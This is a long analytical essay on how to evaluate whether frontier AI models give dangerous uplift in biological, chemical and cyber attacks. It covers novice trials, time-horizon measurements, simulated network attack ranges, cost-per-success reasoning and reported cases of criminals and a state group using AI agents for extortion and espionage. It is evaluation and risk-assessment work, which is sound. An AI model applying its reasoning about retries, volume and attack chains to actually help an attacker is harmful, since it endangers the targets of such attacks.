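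Seventeen of the 29 people with the right pieces and the right method still failed, so hands-on skill made some difference. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio essay from October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak say that the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and learns to run a protocol in order and on time in weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which large numbers of students already learn.

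The Active Site results support part of this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about 6% of people completed three tasks in a row during eight weeks of unsupervised work, and they worked in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Students who become competent in weeks normally have an instructor nearby, so their example is better evidence of how teachable the skills are than of what a person can manage alone. The answer therefore depends on whether a chatbot can do an instructor's job.

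### Novices at a keyboard

The results differ when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices had no science background and answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, either with AI or without it. The models were from the same period as those Active Site used.

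Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight tests. The main reported result is that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval given with that figure is for an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, slightly more than threefold. Human experts, who could use any resource except AI and colleagues, also took four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the comparison would be closer if they had been allowed hours, as the novices were.

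| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | Not tested |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
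| DNA fragment design in ABC-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not in this study |
| Long-form virology (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not in this study |

Both studies can be right, since they measured different things. A novice can score on a written test just by passing on the model's answer. Many more or less did that, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models more tended to do better. In the laboratory, a novice who has the answer still has to carry it out.

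Someone who understands the subject has also done much of the thinking behind a test question, by deciding what matters and stating it clearly. The Active Site participants had to notice for themselves that something was wrong, guess which facts were relevant and describe them to a model. Four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph is the obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. The DNA tasks in the two studies suggest that this difference matters. Novices with AI scored 78% on designing DNA fragments when Zhang and colleagues presented the problem as a computing task, while in the laboratory about half of those who got as far as requesting materials made mistakes on a related task. The people who took the computing task could program, which probably also helped.

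Laboratory tasks also come in sequence, so failing one spoils the whole process, whereas a test marks each question separately. The Active Site data on single tasks also lean towards a benefit.

Long-form virology was the only test on which AI gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and finding that paper was most of the help AI could have given. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. If much of a model's value to a novice is faster searching, a control group with eight weeks to search will slowly catch up.

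### Expert instruction without better results

A third study tested planning, a task between the quiz and the laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In the trial, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans on behalf of a fictional attacker. Some had a pre-release model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model the next day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

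Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a grade rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for plans that people wrote with the model and for plans that they revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this strict standard, and the developers then added protections and retested. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas.

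The specialists also judged the model's teaching to be as good as an expert's or better in 19% of the biology cases and 69% of the chemistry cases. Even so, the chemistry plans did not improve enough to count. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level teaching is now expected of strong models and no longer helps to tell risky models from safe ones.

That finding is evidence against the simple argument at the start of this section, that what novices lack is expert competence, but it doesn't refute it. Participants had six hours on the first day and four on the second, nobody carried out any of the plans, and graders could only estimate what would have worked. Under a strict standard, small gains also count as "no uplift". Still, these numbers are a reason to doubt that a model's expert-level test score measures what a novice can do with it.

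### Does the coach have to be better than the expert?

Expert competence may not be enough because a novice acts on a wrong idea from a model. A specialist with the same idea would often catch the mistake, because the result looks odd or the idea clashes with something they already know.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a specialist's first idea is right 70% of the time, and the specialist notices four out of five mistakes before acting on them. The specialist then does the right thing 94% of the time. A novice who follows a model whose first ideas are also right 70% of the time, and who notices no mistakes, does the right thing only 70% of the time. To bring the novice up to 94%, the model must either be right first time far more often than the specialist or do the checking that the novice can't. In the first case, the threat would require better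 than expert ability, at least in one sense.

There is decent evidence that novices are bad at this checking. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the study by Zhang and colleagues, more than four in five people with AI tried to verify what it told them, but they scored only about 45% on average when they said they were completely sure of an answer. People without AI judged themselves somewhat worse, scoring about 35% when equally sure. Still, anyone who acted on the AI group's confidence in a laboratory would waste a lot of time.

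Novices also struggle to get good help from capable models in other fields. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people used either a chatbot or their usual sources to decide what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Although the models do very well on medical exams, the people using them made no better decisions than those using their usual sources. They often didn't know which facts to give the model, and they received a mix of good and bad recommendations. In programming, *Who's the Leader?* (2025) looked at people fixing faulty machine learning code with ChatGPT. Successful participants tended to lead the exchange, while less experienced ones were more likely to hand over the work and follow ChatGPT's lead. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) adds that a model's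 tendency to agree with its user is especially harmful to novices, because they start with misconceptions that the model then agrees with.

This shows that matching a specialist's answers on a quiz is not enough. The model also has to match what a specialist does as a teacher, which includes asking for facts the beginner left out and spotting errors the beginner didn't mention. That doesn't take superhuman ability, because ordinary supervisors do it every year when they teach students who have never used a pipette to run experiments.

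Supervisors work beside the novice at the bench, but a model sees only what the novice types or photographs. A human specialist limited to the same chat window might do badly too. If so, coaching from a distance could demand more than specialists can give, and the objection would hold. The studies above can't settle this, because none compares the model with a human coach. A laboratory trial could, by adding a third group whose members put their questions to a human specialist through the same interface. If that group finished far more often than the group with AI, it would show that expert competence is enough and that the models in the trial lacked some of it. If the group did no better than people with the internet alone, the evaluators would have to look at where people got stuck, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with the notebooks, to separate the effects of poor manual skill from the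 limits of remote advice.

This third group would also show how much a conversation with subject experts helps, which matters because OpenAI's Tier 2 uses such a conversation as its standard of comparison. But it would take a lot of specialists' time, and trials like this are already slow. According to METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of concentrated work, and it was limited by a shortage of people able to run it, not by money.

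Evaluators could test the same weakness more cheaply by having beginners rewrite questions that specialists answer easily, with a beginner's usual vagueness and missing details. A model that scores 95% on the clean version and 60% on the beginners' version has trouble teaching beginners. Most of these questions would be much easier than the hardest virology items, but a model could still do poorly on them. A novice following a known method will mostly face ordinary steps, so the model's error rate on those steps matters more than its success rate on the hardest ones.

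### Should evaluators test novices or experts?

Some people think the focus on novices is a mistake, even for known weapons. Trained people know what to ask a model and can reject its bad answers, so they should benefit from a new model before beginners do. On this view, help to experts is the early warning, and a company that waits for novices to succeed in a laboratory trial will act late, because specialists may already have had the same help for a long time. Past attacks give this view some support. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, had graduate degrees in the sciences, and a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

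Hong and colleagues offer a reason to think experts gain first. They note that other researchers have reported AI speeding up the work of trained scientists, and suggest that their own results differ because their participants couldn't judge what they were told. There is little direct evidence on whether experts gain first. Gupta and colleagues' list of earlier work includes only one older trial with both experts and students. In that trial, OpenAI gave both groups GPT-4 in 2024 and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

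Novices as a group could be more dangerous than experts because there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but an average of only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates, a ratio of 1,500 to one. Even if a malicious expert had a 10% chance of success, novices would be the greater danger as a group if each malicious novice had more than a one in 15,000 chance.

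The ratio depends heavily on weak assumptions. It treats everybody in the country as a novice whom a model could help, including children and people with no interest in science, while OpenAI's definition requires a basic relevant background. Jia and colleagues cite a figure of about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022. Twenty years at that rate would produce about 2.6 million graduates, of whom 2.6 would be malicious, and the ratio of novices to experts would fall from 1,500 to 13. The calculation also assumes that malice is equally common among doctoral scientists and everyone else, and that a novice's attack would do as much damage as an expert's. Nor does the ratio measure what AI changes. If a novice's chance of success is effectively zero, multiplying it by the 1.42 from the Active Site estimate leaves it effectively zero.

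Forecasters seem to share some of this caution about applying laboratory results to the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They appear to assume that the other barriers would remain.

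The two camps are largely answering different questions. The head count is about who would do the harm once a model is good enough, while the case for testing experts is about who would first notice that a model is getting good. A company could accept both arguments by using specialists for early warning and keeping its threshold for known weapons tied to novices. But warnings from experts would be frequent and hard to interpret, because a specialist who finishes a routine task 40% sooner shows only that the model is useful, as everyone expected.

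Gupta and colleagues go further and deliberately exclude experts. Their first reason is that medium- and high-skilled people can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would confuse existing ability with AI help and inflate the measured effect. That doesn't hold for a trial with a control group, because skilled people would be in both groups and their skill would cancel out. If anything, including them would shrink the measured effect, since they'd have less room to improve. The premise is also doubtful, because training in one part of biology falls far short of knowing every step.

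Their second reason is better. Most safety frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a credible threat, and a trial with experts wouldn't test that. This reason fits OpenAI and Anthropic's published thresholds for known weapons. It would not justify leaving experts out of an evaluation of novel weapons, because OpenAI's clause on those names an expert as the user.

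Experts are also harder to study than novices because they differ more from one another. Novices are similar enough that a trial can split them at random and expect the groups to match. Experts can range from a researcher three years past a doctorate to the head of a virology laboratory. Evaluators can get around this by having each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing the results. Half the participants would use AI first. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their ten non-scientists.

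The studies of novices don't cover people with slightly more training than their participants. Gupta and colleagues limited their biology group to people who had not finished a biology degree. Active Site turned away anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on work in the main techniques, which would exclude many biology graduates. Anthropic's earlier threshold and OpenAI's current one both cover such graduates. They know enough to notice some of a model's errors, and there are far more of them than people with doctorates, so they may well be the first group that expert-level help enables to make a known weapon.

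## How can expert-level ability become dangerous through reliability, scale and cost?

A novice following a known method needs the model to get ordinary steps right nearly every time, and so does a skilled criminal who leaves it to do a long job alone. An expert could do each step. The danger comes from how rarely the model fails, how many steps it can complete in a row, or how cheaply it can repeat them. Evaluators can measure all three with existing tasks by requiring a higher success rate, joining tasks into longer chains, and counting how much a model gets done for a fixed sum of money.

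Evaluators who want a test that experts fail can build one from tasks that experts can do, by requiring a long series of them without a mistake. Suppose a specialist has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each routine task. The chance of completing 100 such tasks without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and the chance of completing 500 is under 1%. A model that completes all 500 has outperformed the specialist, although the specialist could do any one of the tasks.

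### Chains and retries

Many paths to severe harm require every step in a sequence to succeed. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a ten-step sequence about 35% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it about 90% of the time. The second model would score only nine percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it would complete the whole sequence more than two and a half times as often.

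Retries can make a model much more reliable on long tasks. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes a chain of ten steps only 3% of the time. Suppose it can try each step up to three times and always notices when it has failed. All three tries fail with probability 0.3 cubed, or 2.7%, so each step succeeds 97.3% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds 76% of the time, even though the model is no better at a single attempt.

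That result depends on the model detecting its failures. If it detects only half of them and continues after the rest, each step succeeds 82% of the time and the chain succeeds 14% of the time.

| Success rate per try | Ten steps, one try each | Up to three tries, every failure noticed | Up to three tries, half the failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 76% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% | 58% |
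| 99% | 90% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A model that is right 70% of the time and catches every mistake finishes the job more often than one that is right 90% of the time and catches half. A quiz can't measure how well a model catches mistakes, because it ends when the model answers. To measure it, evaluators have to let the model act on its answers and see the consequences.

The retry figures also assume that a second try has the same chance of success as the first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks how models do on software tasks of different lengths, casts doubt on this. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is about 50%. Three independent tries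 would raise that to 87.5%, but with METR's pattern they raise it only to about 62.5%, and no number of tries gets it above about two thirds.

Dependence between steps can also help an attacker. A badly run network tends to be weak throughout, so the steps of an attack on it may succeed or fail together. If ten steps with a 90% success rate always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 90% of the time, instead of 35% if the steps were independent. An attacker who doesn't need to breach a particular target can also move on after a failure. A chain that works 3% of the time on any one target has a 95% chance of working at least once across a hundred unrelated targets.

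The success rate that evaluators should require therefore depends on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Someone growing a pathogen loses weeks of work and scarce materials with each failure, so a model that is right half the time may be little use. But an attacker who automates attacks on thousands of companies can tolerate a failure rate of 97%. If evaluators required 80% success for that threat, they would recognize the danger only long after it had begun.

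### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons combine reliability with task length. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage rather than how long it works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

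The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's 50% figure for GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes. The gap is large because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. With these two figures, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.8, and the same curve would reach 99% only at tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

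Longer chains explain only part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. For GPT-5 the ratio is about 5.5. The difference makes sense if the model can't do some kinds of short tasks at all, which fits the third of tasks that it always fails. Raising the required success rate therefore tests partly for careless mistakes and partly for missing skills.

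METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Much of the progress was therefore the kind that improves results in the retry arithmetic. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

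On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. A few weeks earlier, METR (2026) had reported that its results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis as its task set saturated, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

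Outside analysts mostly trust METR's time horizon trend more than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

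On 20 November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. Longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but someone has to estimate how long each task would take a person, and timing people on very long tasks is expensive.

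Models are also much less reliable on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. From such data, the commentator Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own staff would finish many of the same tasks faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so his numbers are estimates. Still, METR's 80% horizon is probably much longer than the jobs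 a criminal could safely hand over to a model.

A time horizon also doesn't measure volume. METR treats solving a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. That is sensible for measuring difficulty, but the criminal group from the discussion of OpenAI's thresholds could become a hundred times more dangerous by going from ten break-ins a month to a thousand, without any change in its model's time horizon.

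### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) applies the same method to cyber security. Attempts in this field often take few resources, and it is usually obvious whether one has worked, so retrying is more practical than in a laboratory.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes a set of self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon, the length of task the model is expected to complete 80% of the time, at 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks. Leaving out any one model gives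 an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon would take a little over two years to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task. Yet Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, well under a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Six tasks are too few to determine a horizon, and AISI says it can't tell whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

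AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, these models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. The limit made the test harder without changing any of the tasks, but AISI acknowledges that its results therefore understate what an attacker with a bigger budget could do.

AISI tests longer attack chains on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower",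 in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before.

If the 32 steps were independent, 3 successes in 10 runs would imply about 96.3% reliability per step, and 6 in 10 about 98.4%. That difference would be hard to see in a test of single steps. With so few runs, though, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower is some further evidence that the newer version really was better.

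Neither range shows how the model would perform on a network that people are monitoring. The simulated networks are small and have no active defences, and the model starts with access to them. These limitations matter most for retries. On an undefended network, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five runs. If each failed run had an even chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the attacker's overall chance would never exceed about 46%, however many runs it made. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which will make them more demanding without making any step harder for an expert to carry out.

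### Output per dollar

Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't improve, but its cost per success can keep falling. If each run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. Suppose a run costs $500. A model that succeeds 3% of the time then costs about $17,000 per success, one that succeeds 30% of the time costs about $1,700, and one that succeeds 60% of the time costs about $830. If the price of a run later falls to $50, the 60% model's cost per success falls to about $83, though its success rate hasn't changed. An evaluator who records only success rates would miss this tenfold saving for a criminal.

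Some companies already mention cost in their thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares published cyber thresholds. One, from the AI start-up Magic, covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta's threat scenarios include attacks that cost significantly less than equivalent services on the black market. An evaluator can check clauses like these by running a model on expert-level tasks with a fixed budget and comparing the cost with what people charge for the same work.

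A cost test measures danger only where the expense or labour of an attack was holding attackers back. A company's customer database may be safe because breaking in would cost more than the data is worth, so a cheaper attack could put it at risk. A well-funded, well-staffed government gains less from a lower price, though its skilled staff are also limited. Token prices change often, so evaluators would have to report token counts as well as dollar costs.

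### What attackers have done with AI so far

In most published cases of misuse, AI let people do more work, or work they lacked the skill to do. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic found on its service in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a single month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Jackson and colleagues also mention people with no expertise in cryptography who sell ransomware, and North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability who keep engineering jobs at large companies.

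None of these cases, as described, required a technique that human experts lacked. The 17 extortions combined familiar activities, and the surprise was that one unskilled person managed so many so quickly. The sponsors of the espionage campaign presumably already had skilled staff, so the AI mainly added labour and speed. These attackers gained something that a test above expert level wouldn't have measured, which supports testing for reliability and cost.

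These cases are weaker evidence about the future. The models involved were from 2025 and were less skilled than those of late 2026. Companies also find misuse by looking for suspicious activity on their own services, so they are more likely to catch a noisy campaign against many victims than a single quiet attack that uses a new technique. Attackers with a new technique also have good reason to hide it. We should therefore expect most published cases to involve high-volume attacks, even if new techniques were fairly common.

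### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's decision of 1 September 2026 to place GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber security does not necessarily mean that the model is more skilled than the best human attackers. OpenAI's description of that level is mostly about breadth and autonomy, since it refers to many well-protected systems and no person guiding each step. Only "well-protected" indicates the level of skill, and top human researchers already meet that standard.

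So the published finding is consistent with a model that matches strong researchers on each system and can work on far more systems at once, or with one that finds flaws no researcher could. OpenAI's rating doesn't have to distinguish between the two, because either would meet the threshold. That is reasonable from a safety point of view. Defenders who receive a hundred serious flaws in a week can't fix them all before someone uses them, even if a good researcher could have found each one.

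It would be hard to find out whether Astra is more skilled than top researchers or only faster and able to do more work. A flaw may survive for years in widely used software because nobody has looked at that part of the program for long, so finding one doesn't by itself show superhuman skill. A better check would give top researchers the same software, the same tools and several months, without telling them where the flaw is. If they usually found it, Astra's advantage would be speed and volume, but if they usually missed it, that would be some evidence that Astra is more skilled. The check would take months of work from people whom defenders badly need, and the result might not change which safeguards the model requires.

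### Defences that volume can't wear down

The case for measuring volume has a limit, because repeated attempts do not help a model that has no chance of completing a step. Modern encryption is an example. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a billion machines each testing a billion keys per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. Adding more competent cryptographers who know only the existing methods would not help either. Breaking the encryption would require a new mathematical discovery, a new type of computer or a mistake in how someone used it.

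Attackers usually get around encryption rather than break it. They steal a password, trick an employee or find a server that someone forgot to update, and making many attempts helps a lot with all of these. Many attempts help less against the few targets where defenders have closed these routes, which may include some of the systems whose failure would do the most damage. For these targets, a test made of expert-level tasks could give a false sense of safety, because a model that performs every known technique reliably might still fail where a less reliable model with one new idea would get in.

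Once one model or person has found a new technique, others can often repeat it with ordinary skill, and the cost of using it falls to the cost of running the steps. Such an attack needs above-expert ability only for the discovery, and expert-level reliability after that. Tests of volume would measure the repetition well but not the ability to discover the technique.

It is hard to tell a success rate of zero from a very small one. If a model fails a task in all of 10 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 failures in a row, the upper limit is about 0.3%. But at that rate, an attacker who could afford another 1,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A few failed runs therefore can't show that a defence would hold against many attempts. To rule out this danger, evaluators need to run roughly as many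 attempts as they think an attacker would, or more.

Some defences seem to hold against any number of runs, so evaluators need tasks that experts have tried and failed to solve. These are relatively easy to set in cyber security, because evaluators can check whether an attack works on a test system. An evaluator could collect hardened systems that skilled teams have failed to break into, then give a model the same access those teams had and a large budget. Most models would probably score zero for a long time, but a single success would be important enough to investigate by hand.

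## Do novel biological and chemical weapons call for tests that experts cannot pass?

In cyber security, evaluators can collect systems that skilled teams have failed to break into and test whether a model can. They can't do this for a new biological or chemical weapon, because the only sure way to find out whether a design works would be to make it. Evaluators therefore have to guess how capable a model must be to pose this threat.

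The argument for testing above expert level is that nobody knows how much ability it would take to make a novel weapon. Specialists made every known weapon, so specialist ability is enough to make one again, but no expert has made a novel weapon and so shown what level a model would have to reach. That level might be a good specialist's, the world's best specialist's, or higher than anyone's. If it is higher than anyone's, a model could match every living expert without adding to the danger, and evaluators with only expert-level tests couldn't tell when a model reached the dangerous level.

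A novel weapon can be missing for reasons other than a lack of ability. Few people have the skill to design one, nearly all of them have no wish to, and the work would take a team, money and time. Some novel weapons may therefore be within reach of today's best specialists. If so, the main protection is that such people are rare and hard to recruit, and that protection fails once a model can do their work. A test that the best specialists fail would then give its warning only after a model had passed that point.

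Both arguments could be right about different weapons. An evaluator who wants a timely warning has to watch for the least demanding weapon that could do great harm, so parity with the best specialists is the safer threshold unless every such weapon is beyond all of them. Waiting for superhuman ability when parity is enough is also the worse mistake, because the company would miss the threat, whereas acting at parity when the threat needs more ability would put safeguards in place early.

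A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that Anthropic takes to be the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of the threshold among the changes since the previous report. In September the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2.

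### Matching the best people on a narrow task

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold came from Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task, in which the model predicts how sequences will score and designs new ones without being told what the scores measure. Dyno grades the predictions by how well the model's ranking agrees with the measured ranking, and the designs by the measured score of the best one. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model can't have seen the answers in training.

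Mythos 5.1 did better on average than most of Dyno's 57 human participants, so Anthropic concludes that it matches the top performers in the US labour market on such tasks. But Anthropic's higher threshold requires the model's average over eight runs to beat the best participant, and only one run beat the best participant on prediction.

That one run is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model were no better than a typical participant, and its scores varied between runs as much as scores vary between people, it would have the highest of the 65 scores (eight model runs and 57 people) about 12% of the time. Mythos 5.1 is clearly better than a typical participant, because its average is far up the range. It is much less clear whether it is better than the best participant. That person also took the task only once, and part of a top score is usually luck.

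Dyno's other test concerns the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and are used in gene therapy to deliver DNA. The model receives 1,000 unpublished variants of a shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble correctly. The score is the chance that the model ranks a working shell above a failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

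This test has no human baseline. Anthropic set the threshold at the score of ESM-2, a public program trained on protein sequences, applied in a simple way. The model has to beat that score by reasoning alone, without ESM-2 or data to train its own program. Mythos 5.1 did so, with the highest score of any model in that condition. Anthropic also ran four other versions, in which the model could use ESM-2 or train its own program on one of three sets of data. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in two of them.

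A model that beats simple use of a public program may or may not be better than an expert. A specialist would probably adapt the program to the virus, add what other laboratories have found, and do better than the simple version. But specialists might be poor at judging viral shells by eye, in which case the model could already be above expert level. Nobody can tell without human scores, though the model's score is still useful for comparing it with other models.

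Anthropic calls each of the two tests an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel sequences. They are therefore rule-out tests, but only for the part of the threat that involves biological sequences. CB-2 also covers new chemical weapons, which someone could design without predicting what any RNA or protein does. A model that failed both tests could still be dangerous in chemistry, so Anthropic relies on human judges for that part of the threshold.

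### Experts as judges

Anthropic had specialists rate the model's help with catastrophic scenarios from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 1 means it was like a junior specialist with a year or two of experience, and a 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The top grade means it matched a world-leading expert, so the scale has no grade for ideas that no expert could have had.

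The biologists' median of 2 is two grades below that. Those who had also tested Claude Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 level with Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it 0. The chemists' disagreement was thus much larger than any difference they saw between the two models.

The experts rated the scenarios themselves, on a separate scale, as largely feasible. An expert who already knows how to do something can produce a feasible plan with a mediocre assistant, so this is consistent with the modest ratings for help. The ratings for help matter more for CB-2, because that threshold is about a team that lacks such an expert.

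A tabletop exercise that Frontier Design Group ran with Anthropic came closer to that situation. It paired five PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. This protective aim let participants work on a hard problem about engineered pathogens without planning an attack. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists.

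The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both think the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, while specialists kept a modest edge because they spotted small technical points and could suggest alternatives. For instance, specialists noticed that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways would involve a trade-off, which the model hadn't flagged.

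Five teams are too few to show much, though at face value this is the most worrying result in the system card, because replacing a specialist with a generalist and a model is close to what CB-2 describes. There are ten ways to choose the top two of five teams, so even if the two specialist teams had finished first and second, there would be a one in ten probability of that happening by chance. The test could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

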